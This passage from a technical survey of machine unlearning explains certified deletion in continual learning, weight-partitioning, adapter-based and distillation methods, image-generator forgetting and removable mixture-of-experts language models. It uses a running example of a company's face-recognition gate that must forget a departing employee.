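Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extend certified unlearning to networks trained by gradient descent on one task after another. Their method deletes whole tasks, though they say it extends readily to single records. For each new task $t$, the network minimises its average loss plus an equal penalty on changes to all weights:

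$$w_t = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z \in D_t} \ell(w, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert^2.$$

The retrained model is the one this procedure would have produced if it had skipped the deleted tasks. Before publishing a model, the company adds random noise to every weight. The guarantee is the usual $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound of certified unlearning, which limits how well anyone can tell the published model from the retrained model after the same kind of noise is added to it. Here the bound must hold after every task, for any sequence of datasets and any history of deletion requests.

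The noise has to hide the gap between the two models, so the amount of noise needed depends on the size of that gap. Suppose the network has one weight, which starts at 0, and $\lambda = 1$. It learns accounts, sales, marketing and legal in turn. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ for accounts and sales, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ for marketing and legal. Each round of training moves the weight halfway from its old value to the new task's best value.

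| | After accounts | After sales | After marketing | After legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all tasks | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Retrained without accounts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each later task halves the gap, because it pulls both networks towards the same solution.

### Hiding the gap with noise

The simplest method relies on this natural forgetting and stores nothing extra. When someone asks the company to delete accounts, it leaves the internal model unchanged and publishes a copy with noise. The standard deviation of the noise on each weight is

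$$\sigma = \gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{L}{\lambda}\sum_{s} \rho^{k_s}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

The sum covers all deleted tasks $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of remaining tasks that the network learned after task $s$. $L$ is an upper limit on the steepness of the loss, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on its curvature, or how quickly its slope changes. Training on one task stops where the slope of its loss balances the pull of the penalty, so it can't move the weights further than $L/\lambda$. Each later task then multiplies the gap by at most $\rho$.

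With $L = \lambda = \mu = 1$, the factor $\rho$ is ½. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the square root is 4.84. Deleting the accounts task after three later tasks gives $\gamma = 1/8$ and noise of about 0.61 per weight. Deleting the legal task, the latest one, gives $\gamma = 1$ and noise of 4.84, which would overwhelm a weight of about 1.

Deleting one task also increases the noise needed to delete another. If the company deletes both accounts and marketing, only two of the remaining tasks were learned after accounts, so its contribution rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Marketing adds another 1/2, and the noise increases from 0.61 to 3.63.

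### Correcting the weights first

The company can reduce the noise by estimating the gap and correcting for it. This requires storing two things after each task: the change it made to the weights, $\Delta_s = w_{s-1} - w_s$, and the curvature of its loss. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature for every pair of weights. If no earlier deletion complicates matters, the correction is

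$$w \leftarrow w + \sum_{s}\left[\prod_{i} \lambda\left(\hat H_i + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\right]\Delta_s,$$

where $s$ runs over the tasks to delete, $i$ runs over the remaining tasks learned after $s$, and $\hat H_i$ is the stored estimate of the Hessian. In the example, accounts moved the weight from 0 to 1, so $\Delta_s = -1$. The curvature is always 1, so each of the three later tasks contributes a factor of ½. The correction is −1/8, which takes the weight from 1.125 to 1, the exact result of retraining.

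The correction is exact here only because the curvature is constant. In a real network the curvature changes with the weights, so the correction leaves some gap that the noise must mask. The full Hessian is also too large to store. Hu and colleagues tested a classifier with 419,684 trainable weights, whose Hessian would have 176 billion entries, so they used two approximations. The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights. The *Gauss–Newton* version stores how each of the classifier's 100 outputs responds to each weight, which takes about 168 MB per task.

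A hybrid method saves memory by correcting only for tasks learned since the previous deletion request and relying on natural forgetting for older ones. After each deletion, it discards the stored data for all earlier tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100, split into 30 tasks, and deleted 13 of those tasks over eight requests. The error in the table is the final distance between the network's weights, before noise is added, and the retrained model's weights.

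| | Error | Total time (s) | Peak GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 | 932 |
| Natural forgetting | 0.0835 | 261 | 974 |
| Gauss–Newton correction | 0.0087 | 269 | 5,679 |
| Diagonal correction | 0.0094 | 284 | 1,130 |
| Hybrid with Gauss–Newton | 0.0463 | 265 | 2,232 |
| Hybrid with diagonal | 0.0451 | 278 | 1,114 |

Correction reduces the error to about a ninth of that left by natural forgetting. The diagonal version has the best balance of accuracy and memory use, since it is nearly as accurate as Gauss–Newton with a fifth of the memory. The hybrid makes sense with Gauss–Newton, where it more than halves the memory. With the diagonal version, it saves only 16 MB and makes the error almost five times as large.

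The hybrid has another advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that it discards $\Delta_s$ for deleted tasks. The full correction method keeps it so that it can handle requests in any order. At the end of training on a task, $\lambda\Delta_s$ equals the average gradient of that task's loss, and gradients are a starting point for attacks that reconstruct training data. With the full method, a company could therefore delete the accounts department from its network and still hold a file derived directly from the department's photographs.

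### The order of requests

Corrections work best when each request concerns tasks learned since the previous deletion. Suppose the company in the example first deletes sales and keeps marketing and legal. Sales moved the weight by 0.5, and marketing and legal each halved that effect, so the correction is −0.125. If the company then deletes marketing, only the halving from legal should count, and the correction for sales should have been −0.25. The method has to revise its earlier correction, and each revision adds error when the curvature is approximate.

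Hu and colleagues tested this by deleting the same CIFAR-100 tasks on two schedules. For example, they deleted task 10 at step 15 on the orderly schedule, soon after the network had learned it, and at step 28 on the disorderly one. With the Gauss–Newton correction, the final error was about twice as large on the disorderly schedule. A least-squares classifier doesn't have this problem, which is useful in practice because the company can't choose the order in which people leave.

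### Retaining well and deleting cheaply

Natural forgetting makes deletion easier and continual learning harder, because a network that retains what it learned from every old department also retains what it learned from the one that the company wants to delete. Hu and colleagues therefore split the total error into the loss of accuracy on remaining tasks that continual learning itself causes and the further loss from deletion. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises one generally does not minimise the other.

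The formula for $\gamma$ shows why no single value of $\lambda$ works well for everything. With $L = \mu = 1$ and a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound on the gap is only 0.0075 for a task learned three tasks ago, but 10 for the latest task. The network also forgets its old tasks almost completely. With a strong penalty of $\lambda = 10$, the bounds are 0.075 and 0.1, so the gap stays small no matter when a task is deleted. But the network barely learns. In the example, training on accounts would move the weight from 0 to just 0.18, when the best value is 2. On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced both the deletion error and the network's accuracy before any deletions.

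Storing curvature eases this conflict because the company can delete a task accurately without waiting for the network to forget it. However, the storage needed grows with the number of tasks, unless the company uses the hybrid and accepts more noise.

### How far the certificate applies

The proofs assume that training ends exactly at a point where the penalised loss is flat, and that the weights stay in a region where the slope and curvature have known limits. For the CIFAR-100 network, Hu and colleagues estimated these limits by sampling 100 random points within a distance of 25 from the initial weights. They rounded the results cautiously, but a sample can miss the steepest places, so the certificate for that network is only as reliable as the estimates.

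The estimated lower limit on curvature, $\mu = -0.8$, also undermines the argument from natural forgetting. It is negative because the loss of a neural network curves downwards in some directions. The factor $\rho = \lambda/(\lambda - 0.8)$ is then greater than 1, so the bound grows with the age of a task instead of shrinking. With $\lambda = 100$, for example, it would grow by 0.8% with each later task. The actual gap may still shrink, but the company can't use that to justify adding less noise.

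In a further comparison, the calculated bounds exceeded the measured errors. The bound was 0.0222 for the Gauss–Newton correction, against an error of 0.0040, and 0.0899 for natural forgetting, against 0.0465. Even these small bounds require a lot of noise in total, because it is added to every weight. With the experiment's settings of $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the noise vector over all 419,684 weights is about 430 times as long as the bound, which gives a length of roughly 10 after the Gauss–Newton correction and 39 with natural forgetting. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining with either correction, but dropped much more with natural forgetting when the bound was loose. The privacy setting is also lenient. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a result that appears in one of 10,000 retrained models could appear in up to 30% of the unlearned ones.

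The tasks in this experiment were unusually similar. Each contained 80 to 100 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, so the network kept training on almost all of them. At the gate, every task consists of new people, and an equal penalty on all weights usually works badly in that case. Hu and colleagues leave better methods, such as elastic weight consolidation and rehearsal, to future work.

The most important restriction is that the basic guarantee covers only the published model. The company continues training from an internal model that has no added noise. With natural forgetting, this is the same model that learned from the deleted photographs. The gate could run the published copy while the company keeps the internal one offline, but the guarantee would not limit what someone could learn by stealing the internal model. The guarantee also applies to each published version separately, so someone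 who collects several versions can learn more than they could from any single one.

A stronger version protects the internal model too, by adding the noise to it and continuing training from the noisy weights. The noise from one deletion then becomes part of the gap that the next must hide. In the proof, every round of deletions multiplies the bound by $1 + \xi$, with

$$\xi = \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}\;\ln\frac{2dT}{\delta_2}}.$$

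Here $d$ is the number of weights, $T$ the number of tasks and $\delta_2$ the probability that the bound fails. For the CIFAR-100 network, with $\delta_2 = 0.01$, $\xi$ is about 1.8 million. Noise on that scale would make the network useless at the first request, so the stronger guarantee is currently practical only for very small models. Using it on larger models would require a much tighter bound.

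For the gate, the least-squares classifier is the better choice. Hu and colleagues also froze a pre-trained network and trained only the layers on top, so their experiment gives little reason to accept approximate deletion where an exact method is available. If the company wants to delete whole departments without asking anyone for photographs, it can keep separate sums for each department and subtract them when needed. Certified deletion becomes worth the added complexity when a frozen network is not accurate enough and the company has to train the deeper layers too, but nobody has shown that these bounds remain useful at that scale.

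## Removing a class from shared weights

Most companies will receive their first deletion request after they have trained an ordinary network, with no mnemonic codes, separate parameters for each department or stored sums. The weights that recognise Anna also recognise her colleagues, so the company has to decide which weights to change and how to limit the damage to the network's recognition of everyone else. The methods for doing this have no proven bound on how far the result is from a retrained model.

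### Scoring every weight twice

Vahedifar and colleagues' method, Learning with Unlearning, takes the trained network, the pictures to delete and a sample of the pictures to keep. It calculates a Fisher score for every weight on each set of pictures. In early trials, scoring only on the pictures to delete failed because it could not distinguish weights used only for those pictures from weights also needed for the other classes.

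The two scores can't be compared directly. The forget set is small and its gradients are large, so a raw comparison would assign almost every weight to the deleted data. The method therefore divides each score by a cut-off, usually the 90th percentile of the retain scores and the 99th percentile of the forget scores:

$$\rho_r = \frac{\phi_r}{\tau_r}, \qquad \rho_f = \frac{\phi_f}{\tau_f}.$$

$\phi_r$ and $\phi_f$ are a weight's scores on the retained and deleted pictures, and $\tau_r$ and $\tau_f$ are the cut-offs. Each score is divided by its cut-off to give a scaled score. A weight belongs to one side if its scaled score for that side is above 1 and more than $m$ times its scaled score for the other. A weight is contested if at least one scaled score is above 1 but neither is more than $m$ times the other. This table uses invented scores, with $\tau_r = 2$, $\tau_f = 10$ and $m = 2$.

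| Retain score | Forget score | Scaled scores | Zone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 and 0.5 | A, safe retain | Protect |
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 and 3 | B, pure forget | Reset |
| 6 | 20 | 3 and 2 | C, conflict | Push away from the deleted data |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | D, plastic | Leave free for new tasks |

The last weight has a forget score five times its retain score, but neither set depends on it much.

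The margin $m$ prevents the method from resetting weights that other classes need. With $m = 1$, almost no weights are contested, and the method resets any weight that passes the forget cut-off and matters even slightly more for the deleted data than for the retained data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 52.5%, compared with 92.9% for the full method.

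### Resetting, pushing and repairing

The method gives each pure-forget weight a new random value and makes it available for later tasks. Contested weights need more care. Moving them along the gradient $g_f$ of the loss on Anna's pictures would make the network worse at recognising her, but it could also harm her colleagues. The method therefore removes the part of $g_f$ that points along the retain gradient $g_r$:

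$$g^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, g_r, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g^{\perp},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose $g_f = (3, 4)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$. A step of 0.1 along $g_f$ raises the loss on Anna by about 2.5 and the loss on her colleagues by about 0.3. The corrected direction is (0, 4). A step of 0.1 along it raises Anna's loss by about 1.6 and leaves her colleagues' almost unchanged. The protection holds only for small steps and only for the colleagues in the sample, so someone who is missing from the sample may still lose accuracy.

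Finally, the method repairs the network using a frozen copy made before the deletion. It removes the deleted class from the copy's predictions, rescales the rest, and trains the edited network to reproduce these rescaled predictions on the retain sample. The first round of repair adjusts the safe-retain and reset weights, and the second adjusts the contested ones.

When a new task arrives, the network trains on its labels and distils from its previous version, while the protected weights stay fixed. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes with the task known, removing distillation cut average accuracy from 95.3% to 75.5%. Removing the weight protection instead raised it slightly, to 96.4%, so distillation seems to account for most of the retention.

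Deletion looks complete for whole classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the deleted class fell to zero, the same as for a retrained model. A deletion took about 60 seconds on average, compared with 701 seconds for retraining.

### Where the knowledge sat

After the last task, only 0.06% of the weights were in the pure-forget zone, and about 90% were free. Of the roughly 10% in use, 59% to 95% were contested. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that the knowledge to be removed is rarely stored in its own weights.

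The method's cut-off largely determines the 90% figure, so the figure is little evidence about the network. With the retain cut-off at the 90th percentile, a tenth of all weights exceed it regardless of what the network has learned. In runs with cut-offs at the 70th and 50th percentiles, the free share was about 70% and 50%, respectively. Each new task also protects the weights above its own cut-off, so a long series of tasks could leave much less than 90% of the network free.

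The 0.06% figure also depends on the cut-offs, since a 99th-percentile cut-off lets at most 1% of weights qualify. But it still supports the conclusion, because only about one in seventeen of those weights mattered mainly for the deleted data.

Resetting the few pure-forget weights can have a large effect. When Vahedifar and colleagues tested the removal of whole classes on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the original network recognised the deleted class 81.7% of the time. Their full method, which resets the pure-forget weights and pushes the contested ones, reduced this to zero, and so did a version without the push. Without the reset, accuracy was still 67.0%. These results conflict with their reason for pushing the contested weights, which is that removing only the pure-forget weights would "touch almost nothing".

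The push also did very little in some runs because the method limits how far it can move the contested weights. On CIFAR-10, the published formula for this limit let them move by only about two billionths of their overall size. Removing the limit made no visible difference to accuracy on the deleted or retained classes.

Deletion between continual-learning tasks worked differently. In a test with five CIFAR-10 tasks, deleting one class after the third task reduced accuracy on that class to 5.8%. Accuracy fell to 5.2% without the reset but stayed at 96.0% without the repair. In the one run of this test with published zone sizes, the pure-forget zone was nearly empty, so there was almost nothing to reset. The deletion must have come mainly from training the network to copy predictions that left out the deleted class. That training may stop the network from predicting the class while leaving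 much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Relearning tests give mixed evidence on whether deletion removes a class from the weights. After a class was deleted from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one training pass over the deleted images, mixed with an equal number of retained ones, restored its accuracy on that class to 95.4%. A model retrained without the class scored zero after the same pass. On CIFAR-100, both models scored zero.

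The gate must also recognise people without being told their department. Vahedifar and colleagues left this setting, in which the task is unknown, out of their CIFAR-10 deletion test because accuracy on every old task fell to 0% without rehearsal. In the same setting on CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 33.2%, and accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 52 points. A gate trained this way would fail to recognise many current staff even before anyone asked for Anna to be removed.

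### Deleting part of a class

Suppose the gate gave only a person's department, so that Anna was one of many people labelled "accounts". Deleting her would mean removing a *subclass* while keeping the label. Learning with Unlearning does this badly. The table shows how often networks still gave the old label for deleted data on CIFAR-100. The best result is the one closest to the retrained model's, even if another is lower.

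| Accuracy on deleted data (%) | Class, small network | Class, ResNet-18 | Subclass, small network | Subclass, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.0 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Learning with Unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 74.3 |
| UniCLUN | 26.7 | 30.7 | 35.7 | 44.7 |
| BadTeacher | 0.3 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| SalUn | 23.7 | 29.0 | 37.7 | 42.0 |

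Vahedifar and colleagues blame the partition, arguing that a subclass depends on nearly the same weights as the rest of its class, so the pure-forget zone is almost empty. Their CIFAR-10 zone sizes do not fit this explanation well. In the subclass tests with the small network, the zone held 1.2% to 1.8% of the weights, compared with 0.01% to 0.16% in whole-class deletions. The zone was clearly not empty, although a lower forget cut-off in the subclass runs explains part of the difference.

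The repair step is a more likely cause. In the CIFAR-10 subclass test, accuracy without the repair was 9.1% on the deleted pictures and 38.0% on the retained ones. With the repair, it rose to 69.2% and 89.8%, compared with 28.7% and 94.0% for the retrained model. The method can remove a whole class from the old network's predictions, but it has no class to remove when the label stays. Those predictions then pass on what the old network learned about "accounts", partly from Anna's pictures.

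Results were closer to those of retraining when the data were touch and motion signals from 20 people operating a virtual tool. Each person performed every action four times, and the test deleted one repetition. The two networks then scored 88.0% and 90.3% on the deleted repetition, compared with 86.3% and 86.7% after retraining. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the other three repetitions were similar enough for the retrained networks to recognise most of the deleted one. The original networks scored 96.3% and 94.7%, only 10 and 8 points higher than the retrained ones.

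Removing single records is even harder than removing a class. The small network still classified 95.6% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 69.5% for the retrained model.

### The retain sample

Vahedifar and colleagues call their method buffer-free because it stores no examples between tasks. But it needs retained examples whenever it deletes something, by default 10% of them. In the test that deleted a class between tasks, the size of this sample largely determined whether the deletion worked:

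| Retained data available | Accuracy left on the deleted class (%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 62.9 |
| 5% | 25.4 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
| 25% | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-100, 10% of the training data is 50 images per class, more than the 20 per class in a common replay buffer. At the gate, the company would need Anna's photographs and about ten of everyone who stays. It could keep those in an offline archive or take new ones.

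### Small additions for repeated requests

People leave a company one after another, so a gate also has to handle a series of deletions without losing accuracy each time or undoing earlier deletions. *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces GS-LoRA, which is designed for this. It works on an already trained vision transformer with no special preparation, but it does not learn new classes.

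For each request, GS-LoRA freezes the network and adds low-rank adapters to the feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately. It trains only the adapters, about 1.3% of all parameters in the face-recognition tests, by minimising

$$L_{\text{retain}} + \beta \max\left(0,\; b - L_{\text{forget}}\right) + \alpha \sum_{l} \left(\lVert B_l \rVert_F + \lVert A_l \rVert_F\right).$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ is the usual loss on a small buffer of pictures to keep, and $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the pictures to delete. The second term pushes the forget loss up until it reaches the bound $b$. If $b = 5$ and the loss on Anna's photograph is 2, the term adds $3\beta$. Once her loss reaches 5, where the network gives "Anna" a probability of about 0.7%, the term stops pushing it up. Without a bound, training could keep raising the forget loss indefinitely and wreck the network.

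The last term makes the change sparse. $B_l$ and $A_l$ are the adapter matrices in block $l$ of the transformer, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Penalising this norm rather than its square sets weak adapters to exactly zero. For example, if an adapter were a single number $a$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 0.3)^2$, adding $0.5|a|$ would move the minimum to 0, while adding $0.25a^2$ would move it only to 0.2. A more useful adapter, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a - 2)^2$, would stay nonzero under the first penalty, at $a = 1.5$. Zhao and colleagues add this penalty only after some training, because applying it from the start can prevent the network from forgetting at all.

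### Faces and objects

*Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests most relevant to the gate. The researchers used a transformer trained to recognise 100 people and deleted 20 of them at a time in four requests. The second column shows how well the original network recognised the people who remained.

| People deleted | Stayers before (%) | Stayers after (%) | Latest 20 deleted (%) | Earlier deletions (%) |
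|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 0.0 | – |
| 40 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

The model's ability to recognise people deleted in earlier requests hardly returned. A variant of SCRUB retained slightly more accuracy on the remaining people, 76.2% at the end, but after the third request it again recognised people from the first two requests 15.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such methods forget through a shortcut, which a later change can undo.

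They also tested object detection on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that depends on finding objects and locating them correctly. Deleting ten kinds of object cut average precision on them from 43.9 to 3.2, while the score on the rest fell only from 44.7 to 44.3. These adapters made up 0.62% of the parameters. A smaller set, making up 0.15%, left a score of 7.6 on the deleted objects.

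GS-LoRA works less well when photographs are scarce. With four photographs per person, the network rejected all the training photographs of ten deleted people but still recognised 14.5% of their other photographs. GS-LoRA++ extends the method with a prototype for each class, here an average of the network's raw scores rather than its features. It pushes the scores for deleted people away from their old prototypes and keeps everyone else's close to theirs. This cut the share of the deleted people's other photographs that the network recognised to 3.9%. The share was zero with eight photographs per person and 52.1% with one.

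The buffer also has to include everyone who stays. When Zhao and colleagues left out five of these people, accuracy on them fell from 70.9% to 60.9% after one deletion request and to 23.9% after four, even with GS-LoRA++. If the company has no picture of Carla, deleting other people could lock her out.

### Whether the deletion lasts

Hiding a class's output is easy to reverse. To test whether a network had forgotten the deleted people or only hidden their outputs, Zhao and colleagues froze the body of the network and retrained its final layer on pictures of everyone, including those people. Accuracy on the deleted people recovered to about 70% when only the outputs had been hidden, but to only about 17% after GS-LoRA++.

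This is good evidence that the change goes deeper than the final layer, but it does not show that the network matches a retrained model, which might itself score more than 17% in the same test. The experiments include no retrained model suitable for that comparison. The "retrain" baseline used only the small buffer and a short training run, and after ten deletions it recognised just 10.3% of the remaining people's pictures.

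The adapters create another risk. After each request, GS-LoRA adds the product $BA$ to the frozen weights. Anyone who has the separate adapter file can subtract that product and recover the earlier network, which could recognise Anna. The company should therefore merge the adapters into the weights, then delete the adapter file and every older copy of the network.

### Learning and unlearning from two teachers

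*A Unified Framework for Continual Learning and Machine Unlearning* (Chatterjee, Chundawat and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniCLUN, which uses distillation for both learning and forgetting. A single student network copies the outputs of two teacher networks, one for learning and one for unlearning. When the sales department joins, the learning teacher provides the outputs for the new photographs, and a fixed-size buffer of old photographs helps the student retain the accounts department.

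When Anna leaves, the unlearning teacher provides the outputs for her photographs instead. A teacher that can't recognize her might give Anna, Ben and Carla about 33% each. The student learns to copy these scores and stops identifying her confidently. The forgetting has a natural end point, when the student's scores match the teacher's, whereas raising the loss on Anna's photographs needs an artificial bound.

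In the comparison by Vahedifar and colleagues, UniCLUN did not fully delete whole classes, and on CIFAR-100 the model still recognised the deleted class more than a quarter of the time. For subclasses, UniCLUN came much closer to retraining than Learning with Unlearning did, but BadTeacher, which three of UniCLUN's developers also worked on, came closer still. In continual learning on CIFAR-100 with the task unknown, UniCLUN performed about as well as Learning with Unlearning (32.8% against 33.2%).

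Vahedifar and colleagues object that UniCLUN needs both a buffer and a separate teacher model for each phase. For the gate, the buffer of faces is the more serious drawback. The company must also discard any old teacher that was trained on Anna's face.

### Redirecting an image generator

A company that rehearses on generated pictures of its staff has to make the generator forget Anna as well. Heng and Soh (2023) developed a method for this kind of request in *Selective Amnesia*, starting from elastic weight consolidation. If $D_f$ is the data to forget and $D_r$ the data to keep, Bayes' rule gives

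$$\log p(\theta \mid D_r) = \log p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) - \log p(D_f \mid \theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The left side measures how plausible the weights are given only the data to keep. The first term on the right measures how plausible they are given all the data. Elastic weight consolidation approximates this term with a penalty on changes to important weights. The second term makes images in the forget set less likely. The penalty that protects old knowledge when a network learns can therefore also help preserve the remaining knowledge when it forgets a class.

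Directly lowering the likelihood of Anna's images is unreliable. Diffusion models and some other generators train on a lower bound of the likelihood, and pushing down a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood itself falls. Heng and Soh therefore train the generator to produce something else when someone asks for the forgotten subject. They minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x|c_f)}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid c_f)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|c_r)}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid c_r)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2.$$

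The first term trains the generator to produce images from a replacement distribution $q$ when given the forgotten prompt $c_f$. In one test with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, the name of a famous actor produced pictures of an ordinary middle-aged man. The second term rehearses other prompts $c_r$ on images that the original generator made, so the method needs no stored training data. The last term is the usual penalty, with $\theta^*$ as the original weights.

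Generated rehearsal images can reproduce training photographs, so the company should delete them afterwards. The Fisher scores take a lot of computation for diffusion models, and someone must choose the replacement by hand. Heng and Soh also found broad concepts such as nudity harder to remove than particular people. After a successful replacement, the original prompt no longer produces the person, but another prompt might.

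Vahedifar and colleagues adapted Learning with Unlearning to Stable Diffusion, using a similar redirection. This version changes only the plastic weights and leaves even the pure-forget weights alone. On prompts for nude images, a detector found nudity in 40.0% of the original generator's images and 13.3% after the change. SalUn reduced the rate to 0.6%, and changing a random selection of weights reduced it to zero. But both altered unrelated images much more, so the choice of weights seems to matter more for preserving other images than for suppressing nudity.

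### Matching the method to the request

| Request | Method to try first | Data needed at deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One whole class from an ordinary classifier, task known | Learning with Unlearning | Pictures of the class and about 10% of the retained data |
| A series of classes from a pre-trained transformer | GS-LoRA, or GS-LoRA++ with few pictures | Pictures of each deleted class and some of every class that stays |
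| Part of a class whose label stays | BadTeacher | Pictures from both sets |
| Classes from a system that already has a buffer and distils | UniCLUN, after checking what it still recognises | The deleted pictures and the buffer |
| A person or object in an image generator | Selective Amnesia | Generated images, Fisher scores and a replacement subject |

GS-LoRA++ is the best of these methods for the gate, because the tests with faces resemble the company's problem and it doesn't require anyone to name the department. The company would need at least eight pictures of Anna and probably as many of every current employee. If it has already deleted January's photographs, it could ask the staff for new ones.

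But those new photographs would also be enough for the company to switch to prototypes on a frozen network that was never trained on Anna. If the company then deleted the old network, her removal would be exact and would require no pictures of her.

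## Removable knowledge in language models

The gate's network has a separate output for each employee, so the company knows what to remove when Anna leaves, but a language model has no such outputs. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it to predict the next token in a collection that may contain trillions of them. If the company trains a language model on its staff's emails to draft replies and Anna then asks the company to remove her data, it can find her mailbox, but Ben's messages and the minutes of old meetings also contain facts about her.

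Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call the missing step of choosing which text to unlearn "forget set curation". Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates it learned the words from. Their tests on songs and books show that the choice of documents determines both what a model can unlearn and what else the deletion damages. The designs below don't solve this problem, because each one starts with text that someone has already chosen.

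### Experts trained by each data owner

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A *mixture of experts* has several feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on pooled data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, instead lets each data owner train an expert alone.

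One method starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer. The owner then trains this expert and its part of the router on private data, and freezes everything else. Since every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well with one another. In a test with four datasets, the average score was 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

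The developer joins the parts by stacking the router's rows into one matrix $W_r$. For a token with features $x$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}\left(r(x)_i\right) M_i(x), \qquad r(x) = W_r\, x,$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$ and the sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If the public row is (1, 0), the sales department's row is (0, 1) and a token has features (1, 2), the scores are 1 and 2. The output is then 27% public expert and 73% sales expert.

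To remove the sales data, the developer deletes the sales expert and its row, with no further training. The removal is exact because, as with one network per task, no other expert trained on those data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

An optional last step weakens the guarantee. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer tunes all the router rows together on these selections. After an owner's data is deleted, the remaining rows still depend slightly on it. The developer can avoid this by repeating the tuning without that owner's selection or by skipping the tuning. Skipping it lowered the average score over 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

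Separate training reduces accuracy somewhat. With four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation. Training it on as much data as FlexOlmo raised its score to 51.5 but took twice the computation.

Without retraining, the developer can only delete an owner's whole dataset. If the sales department counts as one owner, removing just Anna's mailbox means retraining the sales expert on the remaining data, as SISA does with a shard. Each expert in the main experiments trained on 50 billion tokens, so retraining one takes a lot of compute, though much less than retraining the public model.

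### What the owners give away

Owners share weights trained on their documents but never the documents themselves. Shi and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could recover from the weights. They took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, generated ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

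An attacker could recover 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained further on the same data. The rate was 0.1% for a public model that had not trained on this dataset, because some documents' openings have only one likely continuation. The higher rate, equal to about 160 of the 10,000 documents, probably better reflects an owner's risk, since anyone who receives an expert can run it without the others. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for owners with sensitive data. Their own "closed" datasets were mostly public text standing in for private data, so no hospital or bank has yet tested the arrangement with confidential data.

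The router row can also leak information about the owner's data. It starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, so it represents the whole dataset. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo reveals this average directly, and proposes mixing public documents into it. This somewhat overstates the problem, because training changes the row before the owner shares it. But an owner with few documents still has reason to worry, since each one has a large effect on the average.

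*DistMoE* (2026) reports that the router scores from different owners are not comparable. Each owner's row is trained only to compete with the public row, so a sales email might score 3 on the sales row and 10 on the legal row. FlexOlmo subtracts a bias from each private score to limit this problem. *FlexMoRE* (2026) argues that full-size experts need too much memory and lets owners contribute low-rank ones instead.

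### Steering knowledge into marked weights

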